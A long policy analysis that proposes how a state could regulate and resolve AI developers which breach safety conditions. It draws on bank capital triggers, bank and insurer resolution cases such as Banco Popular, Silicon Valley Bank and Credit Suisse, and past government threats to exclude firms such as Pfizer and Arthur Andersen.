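Banks measure their capital in dollars and report it every quarter under common rules. Safety conditions have no common unit, so it makes little sense to add up a missed re-test, a weak password system and a refusal to admit inspectors. A weighted score would let a developer offset a serious security flaw by filing paperwork on time.

The bank rules avoid a similar problem by categorizing each bank by its worst capital ratio. An AI scheme could likewise categorize a developer by its most serious uncorrected breach. The law would still have to rank possible breaches in advance, and people would disagree about the ranking.

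Automatic triggers work best with events that both sides can verify, such as a missed deadline for submitting test results. These events come before any harm, so they avoid the delay in bank capital, which changes only after the damage has begun. But a developer can comply on paper by running a superficial test, or by describing a major change as minor to avoid a re-test. Injury counts would be harder to manipulate, but they would have the same delay as bank capital.

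### Automatic triggers or discretion

A fixed sequence of sanctions is most valuable when the firm has powerful political allies. If a minister asks an inspector to overlook a breach, the inspector can answer that the law leaves no choice. This matters because states have often backed down from threats to exclude firms they needed.

However, fixed steps do not end lobbying. The 1991 law lets regulators set most of the capital thresholds, so banks can press for lower ones instead of asking for leniency in individual cases. But a change to a general rule is public and affects every bank at once, which makes it harder to obtain as a private favor.

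The case for discretion is that whoever writes the triggers will get some of them wrong. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that detailed criteria could leave examiners too little room when new risks emerge. AI changes faster than banking, so a test that was sensible when Congress required it might be useless two years later. A developer could then be banned from new releases for skipping that test, while another could pass every test despite ignoring a danger the rules didn't cover.

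Supervisory discretion can also fail, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. A Bank for International Settlements report that GAO cites favors combining rules and discretion, with rules as a minimum and supervisors free to act on problems the rules miss. American bank law already does this in part. After a hearing, regulators can treat a bank in unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, although they cannot move it into the lowest category this way.

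For AI, the automatic steps could set the slowest response allowed. Inspectors could act faster on their own judgment, but to delay a sanction they would need written reasons and another agency's consent, as bank regulators do when they postpone a closure. Bank law also requires an inspector general to investigate the supervisors whenever a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, and the public can request the report. A similar review after any public AI payout would have to establish whether inspectors knew about the missed re-test and, if so, why they did not act.

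## Bank resolution since 2008: owners lose, depositors are protected

Prompt corrective action ends with an official taking control of a failing bank. The official then has to decide who bears the losses and what happens to the business. In 2008 governments had two bad options for very large financial firms. Lehman Brothers went into ordinary bankruptcy, which tied up its clients' money and spread panic to similar firms. Governments kept other firms open with public money, which also helped the shareholders and managers who had profited from the risks.

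Resolution is an alternative to both. This official procedure imposes a failing firm's losses on its owners and creditors while keeping its vital functions running. It aims to punish those who chose or financed the risk and protect those who could not control it. For AI, resolution would let the state remove a developer's owners without withdrawing the public cover that supports the value of the business.

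### Who loses first

Shareholders lose first, because they would have kept the profits. Investors in bonds designed to absorb losses are next. The best known of these are Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay high interest because the bank can cancel them or turn them into shares in a crisis. Holders of ordinary bonds follow. Insured depositors come last, and a deposit insurance fund protects them.

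Suppose a bank with $100 billion of assets loses $10 billion on bad loans. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the authorities could reopen it without public money.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Insured deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ordinary bonds | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| AT1 bonds | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The loss wipes out the shares and the AT1 bonds and takes $2 billion from the ordinary bondholders. The bank then has no capital left, so the authorities turn another $4 billion of ordinary bonds into shares. The bondholders become the new owners, and depositors may not notice any change. This conversion of debt into shares is often called a bail-in.

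The authorities can also sell the bank to a stronger one without its shareholders' consent. If no buyer is ready, they can move the good parts of the business into a bridge bank, a temporary company under public control, and leave the shares and unwanted debts in the old bank.

### The American and European rules

When an American bank fails, the FDIC takes control as receiver. It insures each depositor up to $250,000 and must normally resolve the bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Depositors rank ahead of the bank's other unsecured creditors, and when the FDIC pays depositors, it takes over their claims and keeps their rank.

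The Treasury Secretary can waive the least-cost rule if following it would endanger the financial system. In 2008 the FDIC used this exception to guarantee part of a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets while the bank stayed open and its shareholders kept their shares. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks in receivership, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains.

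Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives the FDIC similar powers over other financial companies whose collapse would threaten the economy. Under the US Code, the FDIC must use these powers so that shareholders and creditors bear the losses and the responsible managers leave, and it must try to recover pay and other gains from the people responsible. The US Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* (2021) forbids the FDIC from acting to preserve the company and requires that shareholders receive nothing until all other claims are settled. Title II covers only financial companies, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover AI developers.

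The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) gives authorities all the tools described above. It also adopts the principle that no creditor may lose more than they would in an ordinary insolvency. If a bondholder would have recovered 30 cents on the dollar in insolvency, they must recover at least 30 cents in resolution.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/1* (2025) sets resolution rules for insurers that apply from 30 January 2027, according to Lexgo's *EU has adopted the Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive (IRRD)* (2025). It is closer to the AI problem than the bank rules are, because it aims to protect injured parties as well as policyholders. Under the directive, insurance claims take losses only after shareholders and other creditors have borne their share.

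The insurance directive also lets authorities step in before an insurer runs out of money, for example when it has broken the law seriously enough to justify withdrawing its authorisation. A similar rule for AI would let the state take control of a developer that had falsified its test results, even if no disaster had happened. But if the state copied the directive's safeguard, it would have to leave the owners of a solvent developer with at least what an ordinary winding-up would have paid them, which is $10 billion in the running example.

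### Banco Popular, 2017

Spain's Banco Popular ran short of cash in June 2017 after customers withdrew deposits. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, sold it to Santander for one euro. All depositors kept their money, and the sale used no public funds, as the Single Resolution Board (2017) announced.

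The losses fell in the expected order. The authorities cancelled the existing shares, then converted about €1.3 billion of AT1 bonds into shares and cancelled those too. They converted nearly €0.7 billion of the next class of bonds into shares, which Santander bought for one euro. Ordinary bondholders lost nothing.

According to FROB, Spain's resolution authority, a provisional valuation had put Popular's worth at minus €2 billion in the baseline case and minus €8.2 billion in the worst case. The low price was therefore no bargain for Santander, which raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to absorb the purchase. In 2020 the Single Resolution Board decided that Popular's investors would have received no more in an ordinary insolvency, so it owed them no compensation.

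Popular's case shows that resolution can work overnight when there is a willing buyer, and that owners are not always the people who chose the risk. Popular had some 300,000 shareholders, many of them small savers, and Santander later offered some of them bonds to keep their goodwill.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, the FDIC announced that insured depositors would have their money by Monday. Those with more than $250,000 would receive part of the excess within a week and a certificate for the rest. Two days later the government abandoned that plan and protected every deposit in full at both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) confirmed that shareholders and certain unsecured bondholders would get no protection and that the senior managers had gone. The FDIC moved Silicon Valley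 Bank's business into a bridge bank and, two weeks later, sold most of it to First Citizens Bank.

So the authorities followed the rules for owners but made an exception for large depositors. The two banks held an estimated $231.1 billion of uninsured deposits in 2022, and the FDIC expects guaranteeing them to cost $16.7 billion. It charged the cost to 110 other banks with large uninsured deposits, much as a guaranty fund charges surviving insurers.

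Officials feared that a run would spread to other banks. They may have been right, but the Congressional Research Service notes that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own. It adds that large depositors now have less reason to check how a bank manages its risks. An AI scheme could face the same pressure to protect large business customers in full. Even if the law covered only part of their losses, a government might pay the rest if several hospitals or payment companies were about to fail.

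### Credit Suisse and its bonds

Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence after years of scandals. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over, with public loans and guarantees, instead of using the formal resolution procedure the authorities had prepared. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion Swiss francs. On the same day FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered the bank to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs.

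This reversed the usual order, because bondholders lost everything while shareholders kept something. The bonds' terms allowed a complete write-off if the bank reached a defined point of crisis, but in October 2025 a Swiss court held that it had not. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and that the public support had only supplied cash. No statute clearly allowed FINMA to cancel the bonds either. The government had issued an emergency provision to allow it on the day of the takeover, but the court found the provision unconstitutional.

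The court revoked FINMA's order but did not decide whether bondholders should get their money back. About 3,000 bondholders had appealed in some 360 cases. The court suspended the other cases until the Federal Supreme Court rules on the first one (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). That case was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). Bondholders have also turned to investment treaties, and DLA Piper (2025) counted at least five notices of dispute against Switzerland. Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court rejected another group's appeal.

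If the bondholders win, it is unclear who would pay. UBS may or may not face a bill of billions, according to *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025). A buyer of a failed AI developer would want assurance before the sale that it could not face such a bill three years later. Rules that the Swiss government published in October 2025 rank AT1 holders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), but they came too late for Credit Suisse's investors.

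The managers' penalty took almost as long to settle. The finance ministry cancelled or cut bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management. In 2025 a lower court ruled against the ministry, finding that neither it nor UBS had shown that "even a single one of the twelve managers concerned" had endangered the bank through wrongful conduct, according to Swissinfo. The Federal Supreme Court reversed that ruling in October 2026 and upheld the cuts, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). Feller and Frey (2026) report in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* that the same court has upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and rejected a claim for damages against the state. These decisions do not settle whether the government had a legal basis for cancelling the bonds.

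### Where victims rank in a bankruptcy

Insured depositors do well in resolution partly because the law ranks them near the top. An AI developer's victims would usually have no such priority, because someone with a claim for damages is normally an unsecured creditor in an American or British bankruptcy. Lenders with a charge over the company's assets are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy and debts such as certain unpaid wages. Victims share whatever is left with suppliers and ordinary bondholders.

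American law already makes one exception, for victims of drunk drivers. If the driver goes bankrupt, claims for deaths and injuries the driver caused rank ahead of ordinary unsecured creditors, though still behind secured lenders. Congress could give the same priority to people harmed by an AI developer that broke a safety condition, but secured lenders could still take most of the money.

Some legal scholars would go further. Lynn LoPucki argued in 1994 that victims should rank ahead of secured lenders, because a lender and a company should not be able to agree that an injured stranger gets nothing. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried proposed a milder change in 1996, which would treat only a fixed part of each secured loan, such as 75 percent, as secured. Unlike victims, lenders can respond to a reckless borrower by charging more interest or refusing the loan.

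Suppose the developer in the running example had borrowed $15 billion. It is worth $25 billion as an operating company, so its shares are worth $10 billion before the disaster. The state pays the victims $30 billion and takes over their claims. The table shows how the $25 billion is divided, in billions of dollars, if the business survives.

| Rank of the lenders | State recovers | Lenders recover | Net cost to the state |
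|---|---|---|---|
| Fully secured | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Three-quarters secured | 12.2 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| Equal with the state | 16.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Behind the state | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Fully secured lenders lose nothing in the disaster, so the re-test matters only to the owners. It is worth $50 million to them (half a percent of their $10 billion). If the lenders rank behind the state, the re-test is worth another $75 million to them, and they can insist on it before they lend. The total is then $125 million, the same as for a developer without debt. Ranking victims first therefore removes the extra damage that secured borrowing does to incentives, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

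Lenders would respond by charging more or restructuring the deal. A finance company could own the chips and lease them to the developer. If the developer failed, the finance company would take back its own property instead of making a claim as a lender. AI developers rent so much computing power that this gap could leave the rule with little effect. A statute would have to cover leases that function as loans, and judges would spend years deciding which ones do.

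Another method from banking would leave secured lending unchanged. A regulator could require each developer to raise some of its money through bonds that rank behind victims' claims by contract, as AT1 bonds rank behind deposits. Investors would know the risk when they bought the bonds, and inspectors could take a fall in the price as a sign that investors were worried. But the bonds would need a better trigger than Credit Suisse's, which left a court to decide whether the bank's cash crisis counted. A public payout above a stated sum would be much harder to dispute. The bonds would settle in advance whose claims come last, but they would add to the $25 billion that the developer is worth after the disaster only if it had kept the money it raised.

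### What has to keep running

A bank's resolution protects payments and access to deposits. An AI developer's resolution similarly has to protect services that customers such as hospitals cannot replace quickly. Somebody also has to protect the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because thieves could copy them while a bankrupt company is laying off its security staff. The engineers who monitor misuse and repair faults have to stay, and the administrator has to preserve the logs.

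Training the next model does not have to continue. An administrator could keep existing services open and suspend new releases.

If a developer's most valuable model caused the disaster and the state withdraws it, much of the firm's $25 billion value may disappear. The administrator might be able to restore an older version, but some customers would leave. Even so, the state recovers more by keeping the firm open than by breaking it up, as long as the surviving business is worth over $10 billion after running costs. If the business lost $1 billion a month, the $15 billion advantage would be gone in 15 months, so a public bridge company would need a deadline.

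Resolution would also have to handle claims of unknown size. A bank has records of what it owes each depositor, but an AI developer's victims may take years to prove their losses, and some may not yet know they have any. The state's promise to pay protects victims from most of this uncertainty, but the administrator still has to estimate the total claims before dividing the company's value among its creditors.

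### What there is to sell

Model weights are easy to move and hard to value. A buyer needs to examine them, but anyone with unrestricted access can copy them. They also lose value quickly when competitors release better models, so a slow auction like those used for factories or aircraft would lose most of their value.

An AI developer's staff may be worth more than its model weights, but a court cannot sell employees. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The European Union expects authorities resolving a failing insurer to have more time than those resolving a bank, because insurers have no real equivalent of a bank run. An AI developer could be more like a bank in this respect, because its researchers could leave quickly, as depositors do in a run.

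A computing contract that secures scarce chips at last year's price is valuable, but a developer may also have promised to buy far more computing than it can use, and Anthropic's commitments are several times the cash it holds. American bankruptcy law generally lets a company drop a burdensome contract and leave the supplier with an unsecured claim. The supplier then competes with the victims, or with the state that has paid them, unless the law ranks its claim lower. If a contract is worth keeping, the administrator needs the supplier to continue. The new insurance directive lets authorities require other companies in the same group to provide essential services. Many AI developers rent their computers from outside companies, so a law for AI would need to extend this power to outside suppliers and guarantee payment for what they deliver during the resolution.

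Authorities could reduce these problems by planning ahead. European insurance authorities will be able to make an insurer change its structure if its failure would otherwise be too hard to manage. A plan for an AI developer could place the service customers use, along with its security staff and computing contracts, in a separate subsidiary. It could also list the people needed to run the models safely and what it would take to keep them.

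### Who could buy the developer, and would it be safer?

Rival developers are the most obvious buyers because they could run the models and would value the staff. But selling to a rival would leave fewer developers to share the cost of the next failure, and more customers dependent on the same systems. Switzerland accepted a similar trade-off when UBS took over its only large domestic competitor, and ended up with a bank whose assets exceed the country's annual output. Cloud computing companies could also afford to buy a developer, but some already own shares in one and might lose money in the same disaster. National security rules would probably exclude many foreign bidders.

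A buyer with more assets has more to lose. If it guaranteed the developer's debts, the re-test would be worth $150 million to it (half a percent of the state's full $30 billion claim), compared with $125 million to the old owners, but that is still less than the test costs. The buyer would also inherit the same code and many of the same people, and after paying $25 billion it might want to release products quickly. The state can make the overdue re-test a condition of the sale and refuse to cover new models until the buyer has run it. A strict condition may lower the sale price, but the state should accept that.

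If no suitable buyer appears, the state could exchange its claim for shares and own the developer temporarily. It would then supervise a company whose profits repay the treasury, so a finance minister might want a quick release as much as any private owner would. A separate public trustee could hold the shares, while the safety inspectors keep their own budget and powers.

Victims should not have to become shareholders in the company that harmed them. After the Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt over wildfires that its equipment had started, its $13.5 billion settlement with the victims was meant to be half cash and half PG&E shares. People who had lost their homes then depended on PG&E's share price, and they could not wait for it to rise as easily as a government could.

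### Does survival amount to a rescue?

A developer that reopens on Monday with the same name and products will seem to have escaped punishment to someone whose data its model leaked. Its business customers keep a service they chose, and its rivals lose the chance to win them. If other developers conclude that no government will close a useful AI company, they may take more risks.

Under resolution, the owners and managers bear the penalty. In the running example, keeping the business running raises the state's recovery from $10 billion to $25 billion and cuts its net cost from $20 billion to $5 billion, while the owners lose everything either way. Friedman's exception for developers worth saving has a similar aim, but resolution can achieve it without leaving the old owners in place.

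That reply holds only if the state imposes the losses, and states have not always done so in full. Popular's shareholders lost everything, while Credit Suisse's kept about 3 billion francs. Recovering money from managers is harder than imposing losses on shareholders. The FDIC sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank in January 2025, almost two years after it failed, and the dispute over Credit Suisse managers' bonuses lasted until 2026. An AI statute could require senior executives to leave part of their pay with the scheme for several years, so that the state would not have to sue to recover it.

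AI developers pay many of their staff in shares, so wiping out the owners would also wipe out the savings of researchers who had nothing to do with the skipped re-test. Those researchers could leave for a rival the same week, and the new owner might have to give them new shares to keep them. If that cost $3 billion, the state would recover $22 billion instead of $25 billion, which is still more than twice what it would get from a break-up. The managers who ordered the release should not receive new shares, even if they are the hardest people to replace.

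## When states have threatened to exclude large firms: theory and record since 1977

Resolution, recourse and exclusion deter a developer only if its owners expect the government to carry them out. A government gains by threatening severe penalties before a disaster. Once the disaster has happened, no penalty can undo the skipped re-test, and a severe one may hurt customers and workers who did nothing wrong, so the threat is no longer worth carrying out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The US government has made such threats to drug makers, flood-prone towns and accounting firms, and has sometimes carried them out.

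### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, illustrates the problem with a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the cost. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build dams. But they can predict that it will once the houses exist, so they move in, and society pays for dams that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

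Officials do not have to be short-sighted to produce this result. In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's model, people first make a decision *x*, such as how many houses to build. The government then chooses a policy *π*, such as how much to spend on dams. Social welfare is *S(x, π)*. A government that chooses after the houses exist treats *x* as fixed, so it picks the policy at which

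*∂S/∂π = 0*

A government that could bind itself in advance would also count how the policy people expect affects what they build:

*∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0*

The extra term is the value of deterrence, which drops out of the first equation because nobody can deter a decision already made. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the flood plain would avoid the problem.

Governments do keep some promises of this kind. The public would gain if the government cancelled a patent once the invention existed, but Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would take this idea seriously. Cancelling one patent would alarm thousands of other inventors. A government has less to lose by backing down from a threat that it rarely has to carry out.

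The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* extends the flood example from dams to relief payments. After a flood, helping the victims is desirable, and the public knows that governments have done so before, so a promise of no bailouts next time may not be credible.

### When refusal is worth its cost

The same reasoning suggests a simple decision rule for public reinsurance. After a disaster, a government that weighs the consequences would refuse to pay only if

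*M + D > V + C*

*M* is the money the state saves by refusing to pay the victims. If the state could recover some of that payment from the developer, *M* is only the part it could not recover. A richer developer can repay more, so for a given loss, the state saves less by refusing.

*D* is the value of future deterrence. Punishment comes too late to change what the developer did before the disaster, so *D* includes only the effect on later behaviour, mostly by other firms. Punishing one firm can influence thousands of others in a crowded industry, but at most four in an industry of five. A dominant firm may also conclude that it cannot predict its own treatment from the punishment of a small one.

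*V* is the cost of leaving victims unpaid. It rises with the number of victims and falls if the developer can pay them itself. A dollar usually matters more to someone with medical bills than to the average taxpayer, so *V* can be larger than the unpaid sum.

*C* is the damage the firm's collapse does to everyone else, such as customers who lose a service. It rises with the firm's size, and can rise very steeply if customers have no alternative provider.

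The table compares two developers, with amounts in billions of dollars. The small one has no assets, and the public layer would pay its victims $1 billion. The large one is the developer in the running example. If the state pays that developer's victims and keeps the business running, it recovers $25 billion of its $30 billion. If it refuses, the firm breaks up and $20 billion goes unpaid. Each unpaid dollar counts as $1.50. The figures for *C* are illustrative.

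| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved by refusing (*M*) | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of unpaid victims (*V*) | 1.5 | 30 |
| Damage to others from the collapse (*C*) | 0.1 | 40 |
| Deterrence needed to justify refusal (*D*) | over 0.6 | over 65 |

Refusing to pay the large developer's victims would be justified only if the example it set prevented more than one future disaster of the same size. Even if the collapse harmed nobody else, *D* would have to exceed $25 billion. But refusal deters owners little more than full recourse that the state reliably pursues. The owners can work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

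The rule also applies to exclusion, but the people harmed are future victims left without cover or, in the health programmes, patients who lose access to a medicine.

### Drug makers and federal health programmes

In the United States, Medicare pays for health care for older people, and Medicaid for people on low incomes. If the government excludes a drug company, these programmes stop paying for its products, even when a pharmacy sends the bill. According to an article on Mondaq, exclusion is mandatory after certain offences, even if the company makes an essential product. For other misconduct, the health department's inspector general decides whether to exclude the company.

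Levinson (2011), then the inspector general, told the Senate that his office had to weigh the risk of fraud and abuse against patients' access to care. He worried that some hospital systems and drug makers were so important that they expected never to be excluded. In *A Perspective on Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, his deputy, Roy (2011), said such companies might think they were "too big to fire" and treat fines as a cost of doing business.

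Pfizer seems to have been one of these companies. It had promoted the anti-inflammatory drug Bextra for uses and doses that the drug regulator had declined to approve because of safety concerns. In 2009 Pfizer and a subsidiary agreed to pay $2.3 billion over Bextra and other drugs, including the largest criminal fine the United States had ever imposed. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*, a prosecutor pointed out that Pfizer had been breaking these laws while negotiating over the same kind of offence at a company it had bought.

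A conviction would have excluded Pfizer from the health programmes. Prosecutors told CNN that exclusion would probably have destroyed the company, disrupted patients' supply of medicines and put uninvolved employees out of work, according to a passage quoted by mindbrane in *The Short Arm of the Law*. So they charged a subsidiary that had never sold a pill, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc.

This subsidiary had pleaded guilty for the group before. In April 2007 it admitted offering a kickback to get better treatment for Pharmacia's drugs on lists of recommended medicines. It paid a fine of $19.68 million, and the conviction brought permanent exclusion, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Inc. Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Kickback Violation*. The offence dated from before Pfizer bought Pharmacia in 2003, according to Pfizer's *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ*. But Techdirt's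 *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*, citing CNN, reports that the subsidiary was created on the day Pfizer and the government agreed that it would plead guilty. When it pleaded guilty again over Bextra in 2009, the mandatory exclusion applied to a company that the programmes had already excluded, and Pfizer kept selling to them.

Without a threat of exclusion, the fines may not have been enough of a deterrent. Bextra had earned $1.7 billion in profits, more than half of it from unapproved uses, according to a CNN report reprinted in Life Extension Magazine. The $2.3 billion settlement was well above the profit from those uses, which was at least $0.85 billion. But a company that saw only a one-in-three chance of getting caught would have expected to pay about $0.77 billion, less than it stood to gain, and could still have considered the scheme worthwhile.

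Levinson responded by excluding individuals. In 2008 his office excluded three executives of the drug company Purdue Frederick after their convictions for misbranding the painkiller OxyContin. It later excluded an owner of the drug maker Ethex for 20 years, after the company failed to tell the regulator about problems that had led to oversized tablets. Levinson argued that excluding individuals could change how companies behave without risking patients' access to care.

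However, the owners and managers whom the office had excluded without a conviction until then were mostly at smaller companies. A loophole also let unconvicted executives avoid exclusion by resigning, as Fierce Healthcare's *OIG asks for authority over Medicare fraud* reported.

### Towns that break the flood rules

The National Flood Insurance Program sells federal flood insurance only in communities that adopt and enforce minimum rules for building in flood-prone areas. If a community enforces the rules poorly, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can put it on probation, which adds $50 to every policyholder's bill, and then suspend it. If a community repeals its rules, FEMA must suspend it. Residents of a suspended community cannot buy or renew federal flood policies. Heavy losses alone are not grounds for removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction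 to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*.

Some disaster relief continues after a community is suspended from the flood insurance programme. FEMA's *Disaster Assistance When a Community is Not Participating* (2024) lists the help still available in flood-prone areas after a flood, including emergency work, rent and temporary housing. For damaged homes and belongings, FEMA pays only for items that nobody could have insured. But if the community qualifies for the programme and joins within six months of the disaster declaration, its residents may become eligible for the rest of the aid.

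A town can therefore stay out of the programme until a flood comes. When floods hit Wisconsin in 2008, about 50 communities there had dropped out, including the badly damaged Lake Delton. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that state officials planned to help them rejoin so that residents could claim for damage that had already happened. But to rejoin, a town must adopt enforceable building rules and, if it has made the flood danger worse, do what it can to remedy that.

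Suspension is still a serious penalty, but it mainly hurts homeowners, who do not write the town's rules. Federal flood insurance covers up to $250,000 of damage to a house, while federal grants to households after a flood averaged about $3,000 in one study of the years 2000 to 2011.

A dispute in Florida shows how hard it can be to impose even a mild penalty after a disaster. Hurricane Ian devastated Lee County in 2022. In March 2024 FEMA announced that it would withdraw discounts of up to 25 percent from more than 115,000 flood insurance policyholders there, which would cost the average household about $300 a year. FEMA cited unpermitted work and poor monitoring of the rebuilding. WLRN (2024) reported that the mayor of Cape Coral called FEMA "the villain in this nightmare". Federal officials had said the decision was binding, but the county commissioners voted unanimously to fight it, according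 to WUSF (2024). Members of Congress also objected in a letter (Office of Rep. Donalds, 2024).

FEMA then granted a series of 30-day extensions. Political pressure may have contributed, but the Miami Herald also reported that FEMA might already have had many of the missing documents and that the communities had misunderstood some of its requests. Later that year, FEMA gave five communities until 18 November to correct their remaining failures or go on probation.

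Congress has shown similar leniency towards the flood programme itself. In 2017, when the programme reached its $30.4 billion borrowing limit, Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt so that the programme could keep paying claims. Congress might also relax a fixed cap on a public reinsurance layer if losses reached it.

### Measuring the effect of expected relief

People who expect relief after a disaster may buy less insurance or take fewer precautions. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout attributes it to governments' failure to charge for that relief.

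Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, studied American flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011 and found that FEMA grants to households reduced the average amount of insurance bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That was more than the average grant but only about 3 percent of average coverage. The number of people with insurance did not fall, probably because grant recipients have to buy a policy. Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect.

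*Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) excludes households that might have received aid before, to avoid the effect of that requirement. It uses a 2010 survey of 548 property owners near the Gulf Coast. Those who thought they could get a grant for home repairs were 25 to 42 percent less likely to have flood insurance. Landry and colleagues estimate that charity hazard could account for 817,000 uninsured homes nationwide.

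Landry and colleagues' result depends on a statistical adjustment. An earlier study of the same survey found that people who expected aid were more likely to be insured. That could happen even if expecting aid does not encourage people to insure, for instance if people who worry about hurricanes both learn about grants and buy policies. They therefore relied on differences in expectations that came from the local history of federal aid and from political representation. This method works only if those factors do not affect insurance in other ways. Past aid might, for example, have paid for better drainage, which would give residents a separate reason not to insure.

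Other research is mixed. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal grants for clean-up and public infrastructure reduced the share of households with flood insurance. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2 percent more policies in the year after a federal payout, possibly because grant recipients must buy insurance. *Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial in Mongolia and found no evidence that cash payments during a severe winter made herders less likely to insure their livestock, though it could not rule out a drop of up to 2 percentage points.

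Relief probably discourages some insurance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The studies measure how households respond to fairly small payments, so they are only weak evidence about how a large company would respond if it expected the state to pay its victims billions.

Charity hazard also means that a state saves little by excluding a firm from public cover if it later pays relief to the firm's victims, which makes *M* smaller. In *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World*, Gruber and Solomon (2026) found a similar shift in costs after a recent reform raised many flood premiums to match the risk. As people bought less insurance, some of the cost moved to disaster aid. They estimate that the government should subsidise flood insurance by 52 percent, partly because of this shift.

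### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after a huge fraud. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its work for Enron. The firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it, according to *Indicting Corporations Revisited* (Ainslie 2006).

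Because of the conviction, Andersen lost the right to audit public companies, which *Indicting Corporations Revisited* compares to death for an accounting firm. Prosecutors had not tried to show that the firm's management as a whole was corrupt, and only one partner faced criminal charges personally. The US Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, as JD Supra's *The Destruction Of Arthur Andersen And The Use Of DPAs* notes, but by then little of the firm remained.

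The Arthur Andersen case shows that the government can carry out a threat that destroys a large firm, but may not be able to undo the harm if it made a mistake. The case is weaker evidence that a conviction alone can destroy a healthy company. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, the law professor Samuel Buell describes Andersen as "already gravely wounded" by the Enron scandal and points out that BP and Siemens survived criminal convictions.

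Prosecutors nevertheless became wary of convicting large companies. They now often use deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file a charge but drop it later if the company pays, reforms and cooperates. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. The usual justification is that a conviction could put another company out of business, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* explains.

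Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, argues that this fear is exaggerated because convictions have not had the terrible consequences people assumed. A plea agreement can also require the same reforms as a deferred prosecution. Markoff would therefore reserve deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

Prosecutors choose which companies to convict, which weakens Markoff's evidence. If they avoid convicting companies that would collapse, most convicted companies will survive. Pfizer's survival after the Bextra case, for example, shows little about what would have happened if Pfizer itself, the parent company, had been convicted. But Markoff's argument holds for companies that do not depend on a licence or a government programme, since a conviction does not automatically cut off their income.

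Buell warns that prosecutors must sometimes accept severe consequences, or companies will stop believing the threat. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem again. Each decision to spare a company may be reasonable, but together they lead other companies to expect the same treatment.

### What makes a threat believable

An automatic rule works best when nobody can block its trigger. FEMA sends warning letters six months, 90 days and 30 days before suspending a community that has not adopted the required flood rules, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suspension of Community Eligibility*. The trigger is easy to verify, and the community can avoid suspension by adopting the rules. In the health programmes, exclusion was just as automatic, but it depended on a conviction, so prosecutors who wanted to spare Pfizer could do so by convicting a different company.

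An independent agency can resist political pressure. *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) calls for a reinsurer with clear authority to pay claims and political independence in setting prices, and cites the flood programme as a warning of how politics can interfere with pricing. But independence does not reduce the harm that a penalty causes, so an independent inspector general could still spare a drug maker because patients need its medicines. None of these cases shows an independent agency excluding a dominant firm.

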